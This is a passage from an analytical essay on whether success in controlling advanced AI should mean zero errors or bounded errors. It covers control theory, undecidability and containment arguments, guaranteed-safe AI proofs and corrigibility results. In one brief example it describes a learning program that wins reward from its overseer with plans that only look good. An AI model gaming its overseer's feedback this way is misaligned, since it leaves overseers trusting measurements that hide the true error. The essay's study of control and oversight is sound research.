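# Zero Error or Bounded Error: When a Control System for Advanced AI Counts as Working

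## The two standards and the terms they use

A control system keeps another system's behaviour within set requirements. Examples include a thermostat, an aircraft's autopilot, and the combination of people and programs that oversees an AI model. There are two standards for judging whether a control system works. Under the zero-error standard, it works only if no error ever occurs. Under the bounded-error standard, it works if its errors stay below a set size, are corrected within a set time, and do not accumulate. Conventional software and control engineering mostly use the bounded-error standard, with much stricter bounds where a failure would be catastrophic. Researchers disagree about whether the bounded-error standard can also define success for the control of advanced AI.

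Two imaginary controllers each run a chemical plant and make one decision a minute. Controller A makes a slight error in 1% of its decisions, and an operator corrects each error within minutes. Controller B makes no errors for ten years, then opens the wrong valve and kills everyone on the site. Which controller worked?

At one decision a minute, each controller made about 5.3 million decisions in ten years. A made some 53,000 errors and B made one, so B did better on a plain count of errors. Neither controller worked by the zero-error standard, because A made its first error after 100 minutes on average and B made its only error at the end of the decade. By the bounded-error standard, A worked throughout, provided that its small errors and the operator's few minutes fell within the limits. B did not, because its error was larger than any limit a plant owner would set and could not be corrected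 afterwards.

Whether B passes also depends on when it is inspected. An inspector who read the logs in year nine would have passed B on both standards and A on only one, but the logs contained no information about how bad B's next error could be.

### What counts as an error

*Control*, a survey of the engineering field, places feedback at the core of control: the controller measures what the other system is doing and adjusts its next action to the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. The parts need not all be machines. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard-analysis method from system safety to AI, describes a case in which an AI system monitors chat messages for bomb threats and a controller checks samples of its output.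 The control system consists of the controller, the sampling and any procedure for altering the AI. If the controller miscalculates the error rate from the samples, the AI gets the wrong alteration or none, and keeps reporting too many threats or too few.

An error is any departure, however small, from the specification, which is the statement of required behaviour. "Misbehaviour" is the usual word for an error by an AI system. Nobody can count errors until the specification is settled, and changing the specification can turn one standard into the other. Suppose a thermostat lets a room drift between 19 and 21 °C. It is in error nearly all the time, by at most one degree, if the specification is "keep the room at 20 °C", but it is never in error if the specification is "keep the room between 19 and 21 °C". Anyone can rewrite a bounded-error standard in this way, as a zero-error standard on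 a looser specification that states the permitted size and duration of a departure. The disagreement is then about which departures to permit, and anything outside the permitted band is a failure on either standard.

A specification can also be wrong. *STAMP/STPA* analysis of the chat monitor includes a case where the controller cannot decide or encode what good monitoring looks like, so the AI's limits are either too broad and raise false alarms or too narrow and miss threats. An AI system that met such a specification perfectly would make no errors but still fail the people who wrote it. The level of the goal also matters, because, as Chin and colleagues point out, losing control over a minor goal need not mean losing control over the larger goal it serves. For example, a hospital whose scheduling program misplaces appointments may still treat its patients well.

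Severity is how much harm an error does, which can vary independently of the error's size. A misplaced decimal point on an invoice takes a phone call to fix, but the same mistake in a drug dose can kill. A catastrophe is an error whose harm can't be repaired afterwards.

The time horizon is the period over which someone judges the control system. Controller B passes over nine years and fails over ten. With AI, the horizon also matters because the controlled system keeps changing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in Arbital's *Scalable AI control* that researchers should not be satisfied with control techniques that will eventually break down as systems become more capable, or that need continuous innovation to keep up.

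Correction latency is the time between an error and the change made to the system in response. For a thermostat, it is the few minutes until the heater switches. It can be far longer for an AI model, because overseers may have to notice the misbehaviour, find its cause, retrain the model and replace the copies in use. If a model makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a fault takes a week to remove, the model will make 168,000 decisions with that fault. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the worst of them are.

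### Bounded, persistent, cumulative and compounding errors

Even if errors are inevitable, whether they build up until the system fails depends on four properties that people often conflate when arguing about AI.

A bounded error never exceeds a fixed size. If a thermostat's error is bounded at one degree, the room stays within one degree of the target temperature however long the heating runs.

A persistent error is one that nobody corrects within the time allowed. A clock that is always five minutes slow has a persistent error. The error is bounded, and harmless to an owner who knows about it, but the clock fails the bounded-error standard because nobody ever corrects it.

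Errors are cumulative when their effects add up, so that the total grows without limit over time. A navigator using only dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known position and the speed, heading and time elapsed since. If the speed reading is half a knot too high, the estimated position is half a nautical mile off after an hour, 12 miles off after a day and 84 after a week. The speed error stays at half a knot, so the same fault is persistent under a specification for speed and cumulative under a specification for position, which is another reason to settle the specification first.

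A compounding error makes later errors larger or more likely. A false rumour spreads this way because each person who believes it becomes another source. If everyone who hears the rumour tells two others, it reaches more than 1,000 new people in the tenth round.

A simple equation separates these cases. Let $x_t$ be the deviation from the specification at step $t$, $w_t$ the new error that enters at that step, and $a$ the share of the old deviation that carries over:

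$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + w_t$$

Suppose that the system starts with no deviation and that no new error is larger than $W$. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the deviation can never exceed $W/(1-a)$, however long the system runs. If $a$ equals 1, old errors stay at full size and $n$ of them can add up to $nW$. If $a$ is above 1, every error grows by itself, even when no new one follows. Here is the deviation when one unit of new error enters at every step:

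| Share of old deviation that carries over | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correction removes half) | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 (no correction) | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.1 (old deviation grows by a tenth) | 1 | 15.9 | 1,164 |

The error rate is 100% in every row. With correction, shown in the top row, the deviation settles at two units instead of returning to zero, because the new errors all push in the same direction. The deviation is therefore both bounded and persistent. Real systems rarely have a single fixed $a$, and much of the argument about AI concerns whether $a$ would be above or below 1.

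A limit on the number of errors is a separate kind of guarantee. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* observes that in many contexts one can prove that a learning program will not make too many mistakes in total, given a careful definition of "mistake". It is much harder to prove anything about when the mistakes will happen, so even a program that makes only one, as Controller B did, may fail at a bad moment.

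### Controlling controllers

Edwin Chong, then president of the IEEE's society for control engineers, connected the engineering and AI uses of the word "control" in "The Control Problem", his April 2017 column in IEEE Control Systems Magazine. *On Controllability of AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), quotes the central passage, in which Chong describes the AI problem as "one of controlling controllers". Unlike a heater, an AI agent chooses its own actions based on what it senses, so it is already a controller, and its overseers form a second loop around it. Chong located the risk in an instability "of sorts" in these controllers, and thought the problem was not all that different, in principle, from the ones in control textbooks. He left open whether remedies exist and claimed only that control engineers plausibly have something important to contribute.

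If Chong is right, bounded error is the natural standard to apply to AI, since stability in his field means, roughly, that small disturbances produce only small deviations, which need not be zero at every instant. But a thermostat has a thermometer to measure its error, and no such instrument exists for much of what people want from an AI system. In an example from Christiano on Arbital, a user trains a learning program by pressing a reward button, and the program becomes a better party planner than the user. From then on the user can reward only the plans that look good, which may not be the good ones. The feedback loop keeps running, and the measured error stays small however large the true error becomes.

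Chin and colleagues object to the engineering definitions for a different reason. Not everything people want to control is an engineered system, and a school teacher or a political party can be in control without the physical interventions those definitions require. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, and they add that control is not binary. Their definition puts no number on "reliably", so anyone choosing a standard has to decide what that word requires.

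### What depends on the choice

Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the AI control problem and related terms such as alignment. Some are strict. One requires a guarantee that unaligned intelligences "are never created", and another requires that AI systems "remain strictly under human control". A looser definition requires only that AI systems behave "broadly in line with what their human operators intend". Under a strict definition, the problem has no solution if even one failure is possible. Yampolskiy holds that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake, so he calls the problem unsolvable even though he accepts that people can make AI safer. A reader who holds the bounded-error standard could accept most of his premises and still regard the problem as open.

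Christiano's definition in Arbital allows for degrees. He aims to minimise the gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values. He does not say how small the gap must be to count as closed, and he measures overall performance without limiting any single error. His work on low-stakes settings, where no single decision matters much, comes closer to a bounded-error standard.

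*Lenses of Control* describes the bounded-error position more fully, though the essay rejects it. The essay defends "substrate needs convergence", the theory that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, will destroy all biological life through evolution-like pressures. According to the essay, critics of this theory expect the errors of AI systems to stay fairly small. They point out that engineers already run complicated systems with low failure rates and that the few failures do not necessarily compound, and they infer that a superintelligent system would do even better. The researcher Anders Sandberg made a related point on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He said that below a certain error threshold, one can combine error-prone processes into a new process with a much lower error rate, and he believes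 something like this might happen with AI.

The essay grants that its critics may be right about the systems they have in mind, but replies that AGI involves a different category of error. These errors are far-reaching consequences that the designers never tried to think through, some of which change the designers' motives or the system itself. Aircraft engineers, for instance, have mostly succeeded in preventing crashes but have put comparatively little effort into addressing the harm jet travel does to society. This reply treats two claims as one. The first is that the worst errors lie outside the specification, so no error count would include them. The jet example supports this claim fairly well. The second is that such errors compound faster than any control system can correct them. This claim needs its own evidence, but the essay, by its own account, reinterprets familiar facts and presents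 no new data.

Both standards also appear in mathematical form in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a paper on corrigibility, which is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by its overseers. In the paper's exact case, the error terms for the agent's model and its control are both zero, so the probability of failure is zero and every possible run of the agent meets the conditions for corrigibility. A further result concerns a "loss-of-control meter" with a maximum of 1. As long as the agent takes no action that raises the expected loss of oversight, the meter's expected value does not rise from one round to the next. This bounds only the average, so single runs can still go badly. By a standard inequality for such processes, a meter that starts at 0.05, never falls below zero and never rises on average can still reach 1 at some point with a probability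 of up to 5%.

The two standards therefore require different evidence that the control problem has been solved. The zero-error standard requires a proof that covers every situation the AI system can meet, because no finite record of good behaviour rules out a later failure. For the bounded-error standard, tests can supply much of the evidence by measuring the size of errors, the correction latency, and whether the total deviation levels off as runs get longer. But Controller B would have passed such tests for nine years, so overseers need a further argument to show that errors stay below a given severity, for example that the system has no means of causing a catastrophe, or that an independent safeguard would stop it in time.

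## What a zero error rate would require

Computer scientists have a standard way to write a proof that covers every situation a system can meet, even when there are infinitely many. They look for an invariant, which is a condition that holds when the system starts and that no step of the system can break. If the condition also rules out every error, the system never errs, however long it runs.

Let $I$ be the set of states in which the system can start, $G$ the set of states that meet the specification, and $R$ the set of reachable states, meaning all those the system can get to from $I$ in any number of steps. The error rate is zero if $R$ lies entirely inside $G$. Nobody has to list $R$ to prove this. It is enough to find a set of states $J$ such that

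$$I \subseteq J, \qquad (s \in J \text{ and } s \to s') \Rightarrow s' \in J, \qquad J \subseteq G$$

where $s \to s'$ means that the system can go from $s$ to $s'$ in one step.

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow, and an open inlet adds 5 litres a minute. At the end of each minute, a controller reads the level and leaves the inlet open for the next minute only if the tank holds 95 litres or less. Then "the level is at most 100, and at most 95 if the inlet is open" is an invariant. The first condition alone is not, because a tank at 98 litres with the inlet open would overflow within a minute. An empty tank meets both conditions. An open inlet raises a level of at most 95 to at most 100, and the controller then closes the inlet if the level is above 95. This argument covers every future minute without predicting the level at any of them.

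The computer scientist Leslie Lamport coined the term "safety property" in 1977 for a requirement that something bad never happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined it formally in 1985. Under their definition, every run that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can make that run comply. "Every error is corrected within five minutes" is therefore a safety property too, since the violation is complete when the five minutes are up, and the kind of proof that establishes a zero-error standard can also establish a bounded-error one. "Every error is corrected eventually" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, and a finite log can't show that it has been violated. A useful specification needs both kinds, because a controller that never opens a tank's inlet meets the requirement that the tank never overflows but also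 never fills the tank.

A zero error rate always means zero departures from a particular specification, in a particular model of the world. The tank proof holds only if its assumptions about the water are true. If the pressure rises and the inlet delivers 7 litres in one minute, a tank at 95 litres overflows even though every line of the proof is correct. The specification also covers only overflow, so a tank that cracks and leaks poison still meets it.

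### Why "none" is not the limit of "very few"

Claude Shannon's *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956) proves that, in communication, achieving zero error is a different kind of goal from driving the error rate toward zero.

Take a channel that flips each bit, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, with probability 0.1. The simplest protection is to send each bit several times and let the receiver go with the majority. The receiver then gets the bit wrong 2.8% of the time with three copies, 0.03% of the time with 11, and about once in 740,000 with 21. Repetition makes the channel slower and slower, but cleverer codes avoid this. The channel's ordinary capacity is

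$$C = 1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits per use}$$

At any rate below that, a sender can make the probability of error as small as anyone likes by using longer codes.

The same channel's zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which messages can get through with no possibility of error, is zero. Noise can turn any string of $n$ bits into any other with a probability of at least $0.1^n$. Two different messages can therefore always arrive as the same string, and the receiver will be wrong about one of them however it decodes that string. Shannon also proved that no code can eliminate the possibility of a mistake even with feedback that tells the sender, immediately and without error, which bit arrived each time.

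Other channels do allow zero error. One of Shannon's examples has five letters, 0 to 4, arranged in a circle so that only neighbours can be confused. A sender who uses only 0 and 2 conveys one bit per use and is never misread. Using the pairs 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43 instead raises the rate to 1.16 bits per use, still without error. This result depends only on which confusions are possible, not on how likely they are. The sender reaches zero error by using only signals that cannot be mistaken for each other, rather than by making mistakes rarer.

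A claim of zero errors is also fragile. If a channel never flips a bit, its ordinary capacity and its zero-error capacity are both one bit per use. If it turns out to flip one bit in a trillion, its ordinary capacity drops by less than one part in ten billion, but its zero-error capacity drops to zero. Similarly, when we model an AI system, a small mistake about what is possible can invalidate a claim of zero errors while barely affecting a claim of very few.

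### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, condenses the definitions he collected into the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from "a superior form of intelligence". He examines only the hardest case, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who solved this case could handle the easier ones. But proving that the hardest case has no solution would not rule out solutions to the easier ones, and Yampolskiy accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

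He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym for their own good, without waiting for an order. He argues that none of the four guarantees people both safety and control.

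His proof that explicit control is impossible uses the order "Disobey!", which a machine violates whether it obeys or disobeys. This shows that no machine can carry out everything phrased as an order. But the fault is in the specification, which no machine could meet, and its writer can fix it by exempting orders that contradict themselves. A machine that answered such an order with "I can't do that" would harm nobody.

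*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) makes a more serious argument, and the one that bears on the error rate. It argues that partial safety is not enough, because a single failure of a superintelligent system may cause a catastrophe from which nobody can recover, and that full safety is unattainable, because every security system eventually fails. It concludes that people cannot control such a system.

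The claim about recovery is plausible for some failures. A company can patch its software after a data leak, whereas people who have lost everything have no chance to try again. But a superintelligence can also fail in minor ways, such as by giving the wrong train time. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker infer from "one failure may be fatal" that success is binary, which follows only if catastrophes are the only failures that count. On that reading, their standard requires zero catastrophes but allows any number of smaller errors. Whether a smaller error can turn into a catastrophe depends on what the system can access and what other safeguards are in place.

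The "Fundamental Theorem of Security" states that every security system eventually fails, but it is supported by history instead of a proof. Thieves have picked locks, prisoners have escaped from the strictest prisons, and hackers have guessed passwords. These examples show that every kind of safeguard has failed somewhere, not that every individual safeguard will. Most locks may never have been picked. No observation could refute the claim either, because anyone whose system has not failed is told to wait longer. The claim also gives no date for failure, and if the yearly chance of failure falls fast enough, the total chance over all time can stay well below 100%.

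Yampolskiy has better support in a passage he quotes on regulators that respond only to error. A thermostat detects cold weather only through a drop in room temperature. If it always kept the room at exactly the right temperature, it would receive no information about the weather, so a regulator of this type cannot be perfect. This is correct, but it applies only to control through measured error. A heating system with an outdoor thermometer can act before the room cools, and the tank controller closes the inlet before there is any overflow to measure.

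The remaining claim is that, where human existence is at stake, there is "no such thing as partial safety". This is true of outcomes, since humanity either survives or does not. But people have to choose before they know the outcome, when a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is very different from a one-in-ten chance. Yampolskiy accepts something close to this when he describes a compromise in which people give up some of an AI system's capability in return for some control. He thinks such a system could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

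In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider accepts most of Yampolskiy's case, including that complete control is impossible. Unlike him, she concludes that developers should accept "a small but non-zero error rate" and use their resources to detect and limit deviations. Her definition of complete control is stricter than zero error because it includes fully predicting what the AI will do, which the tank proof did not require.

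Yampolskiy would probably answer that nobody could know the error rate. He and Spellchecker ask what data sets could be used to test a superintelligence and what would count as an edge case for it, and they expect that only one real test would ever be possible. Low error rates in ordinary systems, where people learn from failures, would then be no guide. This is a strong objection to anyone who quotes a rate without giving its source, but it does not favour a target of zero, which is no easier to confirm in a system that nobody can test. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also see no conceivable way to enforce a ban on building artificial general intelligence. If people can neither control such systems perfectly nor prevent them, every remaining option carries some chance of catastrophe, and people have to compare the options by how large that chance is.

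### What undecidability rules out

Yampolskiy also relies on theorems about what no program can compute. The oldest is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever, which is known as the halting problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021) uses this result to show that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

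The proof takes any program $T$ with an input $I$ and builds a new program, HaltHarm, around them. HaltHarm first runs $T$ on $I$, sealed off from the world. If that run finishes, HaltHarm carries out an action that harms people. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when $T$ halts on $I$. A checker that could determine whether every program does harm could therefore be used to determine whether $T$ halts on $I$. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, so no such checker exists.

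Rice's theorem (1953) extends the point from harm to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, where behaviour means the outputs a program gives for its inputs. No general method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not apply to properties of the written program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a restatement of the case, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

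These theorems are about methods that must return the right answer for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment just as strictly, requiring the control system to stop the AI when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. Without the second requirement, the impossibility no longer holds. If a gatekeeper runs only programs that come with a valid proof of safety, it will never run a harmful one, provided the proofs rest on a correct model. It will refuse some harmless programs, and undecidability implies that no improvement to the gatekeeper can eliminate these refusals. But the theorems do not establish how many harmless programs it must refuse, or whether the useful ones are among them.

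The preprint's own example has since shown that individual cases can be settled even though the general problem remains undecidable. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it halts, and no general method can recognise one. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues could report only a record holder among five-state programs, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others that nobody had proved to run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record. Proving whether even tiny programs halt can take a lot of work.

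Engineers do verify programs in practice, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as an example. They argue that verification cannot help with superintelligence, because such a system would be written in a language that can express any computation, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because writing the tank controller in such a language makes it no harder to verify. A designer can even verify infinitely many programs at once by starting from components with proofs and joining them only in ways that preserve what was proved. The point about the world as input is much stronger, since a proof would have to describe what counts as harm in any situation the world might produce.

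Other researchers have contested how far the theorems reach. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, says the argument does not preclude practical work on the safety of future systems. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) developed a formal theory of traits such as being contained or being moral, and found that Rice's theorem does not in general determine whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine has them. Deciding such questions is therefore not necessarily impossible, even for arbitrary machines, though Fox calls certainty about any given system a tremendously high bar.

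The 2026 paper adds Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any formal system strong enough to reason about a general-purpose AI contains ordinary arithmetic, so some AI systems will be safe even though the formal system cannot prove it. The gatekeeper can again refuse those systems and look for others. A related theorem by Martin Löb causes more trouble for AI that improves itself. In Haider's example, an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 has to design a more powerful successor, and it takes only actions that it can prove will have good consequences. To approve the successor, it would have to trust the successor's proofs, but a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, let alone that of a stronger system. Designers could avoid this step by having one fixed checker, outside both systems, examine each action the successor proposes. The checker would need a specification good enough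 to judge actions that no person had thought of.

Yampolskiy grants that these theorems concern arbitrary programs and that designers could in principle build an AI to be checkable, but he doubts that they will. He estimates that about 100 of the 10,000 people at a leading machine-learning conference attend its safety workshop, and he generously supposes that each of them is ten times as productive as the others. That gives safety-minded researchers about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, and leaves a 91% chance that the rest of the world will face what is in effect an arbitrary program. The calculation treats the outcome as a lottery among individual researchers, which poorly describes a field where a few large companies build the leading models. But his worry doesn't depend on the calculation. Developers today train a model to produce its behaviour instead of writing that behaviour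 line by line, so even a developer who cares about safety ends up with a program that nobody designed for proof. This makes zero error unlikely under current methods, but that is a prediction about what people will do and doesn't follow from any theorem.

### Proofs and the world they describe

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that powerful AI should run only with a mathematical proof that it meets requirements set by people, and they extend this to the hardware. The plan relies on proofs being mechanical to check, even though they can be extremely hard to find. An AI that nobody understands or trusts could write both a program and its proof, and a checker small enough for people to inspect could then accept or reject the result.

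*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a broader family of proposals, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect everything else, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate, open to inspection, that the AI meets the specification within that model. The certificate can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than prove that the probability is zero, in which case it is a bounded-error guarantee.

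How much such a certificate is worth depends on the world model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proven limit on the probability of catastrophe if the world behaves as the model allows, and $\delta$ the probability that it does not. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

Suppose the verifier proves a limit of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance, $\delta$, that the model leaves out something important. The guarantee is then only that the total risk is below about 1%, and proving a limit a thousand times lower would barely change that figure. The true risk may be far lower, since a faulty model might not lead to disaster. But the proof assumes the model is correct, so it cannot supply $\delta$, which someone has to estimate from experience and judgement. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist whom Yampolskiy quotes, warned users to beware of bugs in a program because he had "only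 proved it correct, not tried it".

The corrigibility proof in *Core Safety Values* reaches zero only in its exact case, and someone must show separately that a real agent fits that case. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker anticipated this in 2016, when they wrote that the best available result would be a "probabilistically safe system", still vulnerable to hackers and hardware faults. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can accept that description, since many of them already aim for a stated probability. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can make $\delta$ small enough.

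For narrow tasks, a well-tried method is to use a model that allows for more than the designer expects. If the owner of the tank assumes that the inlet might deliver up to 10 litres a minute, and has the controller close it above 90 instead of 95, the proof still holds for the surge of 7 litres, but the tank is often less full than it could be. For an AI with a fixed job and few ways to affect the world, such a wide margin may do little to reduce its usefulness. But nobody has a model of how millions of people will react to an AI's advice, and under a model loose enough to include every possible reaction, the AI could not be allowed to say anything.

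Designers can also have a monitor compare the world with the model while the AI runs, and switch the system to a simpler, safer mode when the two diverge. The monitor can catch surprises that the proof left out. But it reacts only after the world has diverged from the model, so safety depends on how much can go wrong before the switch takes effect.

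## Bounded and non-cumulative error in control engineering

Disturbances such as wind, friction and wear affect every machine, so control engineers try to prove that a machine's error stays within a limit however long it runs.

Take a boat that should follow a straight line. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the line in metres after $t$ minutes, positive to the right and negative to the left. In each minute the wind pushes it sideways by $w_t$ metres, at most 1 in either direction. The boat starts on the line and follows the equation that earlier separated bounded errors from cumulative and compounding ones:

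$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + w_t$$

If $a = 0.9$, an autopilot removes a tenth of the deviation every minute. If $a = 1$, nobody is steering. If $a = 1.01$, a fault makes the autopilot steer slightly away from the line. Applying the rule over and over gives

$$x_t = w_{t-1} + a\,w_{t-2} + a^2 w_{t-3} + \dots + a^{t-1} w_0$$

so every passing minute multiplies the effect of an old gust by $a$. The deviation is largest when every gust blows at full strength in the same direction. It is then $1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{t-1}$, which equals $(1-a^t)/(1-a)$ unless $a$ is exactly 1.

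For $a = 0.9$ this comes to $10(1 - 0.9^t)$, which approaches 10 metres but never reaches it. For $a = 1$ every term is 1, so the boat is 1,000 metres off after 1,000 minutes. For $a = 1.01$, the power $1.01^{1000}$ is about 20,959, and the deviation is $20{,}958/0.01$, or about 2.1 million metres. No real boat drifts 2,100 kilometres in 17 hours, so the equation would have stopped describing it long before then, but the boat's steering would not have stopped the drift.

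The wind is seldom that consistent. Suppose each gust causes a one-metre shift and a coin toss decides its direction. With nobody steering, the average of $x_t^2$ is $t$, because the products of different gusts average out to zero. The typical deviation (the root mean square) after 1,000 minutes is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32 metres.

| $a$ | Largest possible deviation after 1,000 minutes | Typical deviation with random gusts |
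|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | just under 10 m | 2.3 m |
| 1 | 1,000 m | 32 m |
| 1.01 | 2.1 million m | 148,000 m |

When gusts are random, the unsteered boat drifts off course more slowly, but its typical deviation still doubles each time the voyage becomes four times as long. Errors that average zero can therefore accumulate.

### Removing an error that stays bounded

If $a = 0.9$ and a steady wind from one side pushes the boat a metre each minute, the boat drifts towards 10 metres off the line, where $0.1x = 1$ and the autopilot removes as much error each minute as the wind adds. The boat is 9 metres off after 22 minutes and 9.9 metres off after 44. It then stays about 10 metres off for as long as the wind lasts, so the error is bounded but persistent.

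Steering harder reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Even an autopilot that removes the whole deviation every minute leaves the boat 1 metre off, because the wind pushes it again after each correction. *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook (Åström and Murray, 2020), shows the same pattern in a simulated process whose controller responds in proportion to the error. At gains (correction strengths) of 1, 2 and 5, the output settles 50%, 33% and 17% short of its target. Some error remains because this kind of controller can hold the rudder against a steady wind only while there is an error to respond to. The response also swings more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

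Integral action solves this by making the controller respond to the running total of past errors as well. Let $S_t$ be the sum of all deviations up to minute $t$, and let the autopilot subtract $k$ times that total:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + w_t - k\,S_t, \qquad S_t = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_t$$

If the boat settles anywhere, $S_t$ must have stopped changing, and it stops changing only when the deviation is zero. By then $kS_t$ equals the push of the wind, so the stored total holds the rudder over and no current error has to. Åström and Murray give a general proof that does not depend on the process being linear, and they mention that engineers sometimes call this result "the magic of integral action". The proof does assume that the system settles. Whether it does depends on $k$, as the boat shows in a steady wind of one metre a minute:

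| $k$ | Largest deviation | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 m, after 19 minutes | Returns slowly, with 0.7 m left after 100 minutes |
| 0.1 | 2.6 m, after 4 minutes | Swings 1.6 m to the other side, then settles to within 0.02 m by minute 100 |
| 4 | No limit | Swings from side to side, soon growing by half each time, and is 64 m off after 10 minutes |

Integral action is very common in industry. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4% of the controllers combined a proportional term with an integral one. But the integral term's running total of past error causes trouble when a correction cannot take effect. In one of their simulations, a car on cruise control climbs a hill so steep that it stays below its set speed even at full throttle, and the total keeps growing. Twenty seconds later the car is back at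 the right speed, but the total is still so large that the controller commands more than full throttle. The car speeds past its target and takes another 15 seconds to settle. Engineers call this windup. They prevent it by feeding the throttle's real limit back to the controller, so that the total stops growing once the throttle is fully open.

### From stability to input-to-state stability

Engineers use the word "stable" in several senses, and they do not all rule out accumulation. Take the boat with no wind at all, and let it start some distance from the line. In the lecture notes *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, Schuster (2024) defines zero error as stable if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

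$$|x_0| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |x_t| < \varepsilon \text{ for all } t \ge 0$$

A boat is stable if one can keep it as close to the line as one likes by starting it close enough. The boat with $a = 0.9$ is stable, and so is the unsteered boat, which in still air stays wherever it starts. The boat with $a = 1.01$ is unstable, because a deviation of one millimetre grows to a metre in under 12 hours.

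Asymptotic stability also requires the error to shrink to zero from any nearby start. Only the boat with $a = 0.9$ meets this requirement. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call a system such as the unsteered boat marginally stable, and they point out that shrinking to zero does not by itself make a system stable. Some systems stray far from the target before they return, however close they start, and a boat that did this could hit rocks on the way.

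Both definitions leave out the wind. The unsteered boat is stable, but steady gusts take it 1,000 metres off course. Ultimate boundedness allows for disturbances that never stop. It requires that, from any starting point, the error eventually falls below the same fixed limit and stays there. If the boat with $a = 0.9$ starts 100 metres off course, its deviation is at most $10 + 90 \times 0.9^t$, so it is within 11 metres after 43 minutes. This definition does not restrict how large the error may get before then or relate the limit to the strength of the wind.

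The mathematician Eduardo Sontag supplied both in 1989 with input-to-state stability, which Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, counts among the most influential concepts in its field. For a system that moves in steps, the condition is that there are functions $\beta$ and $\gamma$ such that, for every start and every sequence of disturbances,

$$|x_t| \;\le\; \beta(|x_0|,\, t) \;+\; \gamma\!\left(\max_{i<t} |w_i|\right)$$

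Here $|x_t|$ is the size of the error now. The term $\beta(|x_0|, t)$ is an allowance for the error at the start. It is larger for a larger initial error and fades to zero as time passes. Inside the other term is the largest disturbance so far, and $\gamma$ converts it into the error it can sustain. The function $\gamma$ is zero when there is no disturbance and rises with the size of the disturbance. For the boat with $a = 0.9$, the inequality becomes

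$$|x_t| \le 0.9^t\,|x_0| + 10\,\max_{i<t}|w_i|$$

A boat that starts 50 metres off is therefore within 27.4 metres after ten minutes and within 10.3 metres after fifty.

This condition is the closest thing in control theory to the bounded-error standard. It limits the error at every moment. Old errors fade, because the inequality holds from any starting time, with the deviation at that time treated as the initial one. Errors do not accumulate, because the inequality depends on the size of the largest disturbance, not on the number of disturbances. A thousand gusts can therefore do no more than the strongest one could do if it blew constantly. The unsteered boat is stable but fails this condition.

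The match is not exact. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, requires only that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ exist, whatever their values. A boat with $a = 0.999$ meets this condition, even though it can end up 1,000 metres from the line. Using the condition as a standard for success therefore requires adding the permitted error sizes and recovery times. The boat that sits 10 metres off course in a steady wind also meets the condition, so if a specification forbids persistent errors, the controller also needs integral action or something similar.

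### Systems that work until something disturbs them

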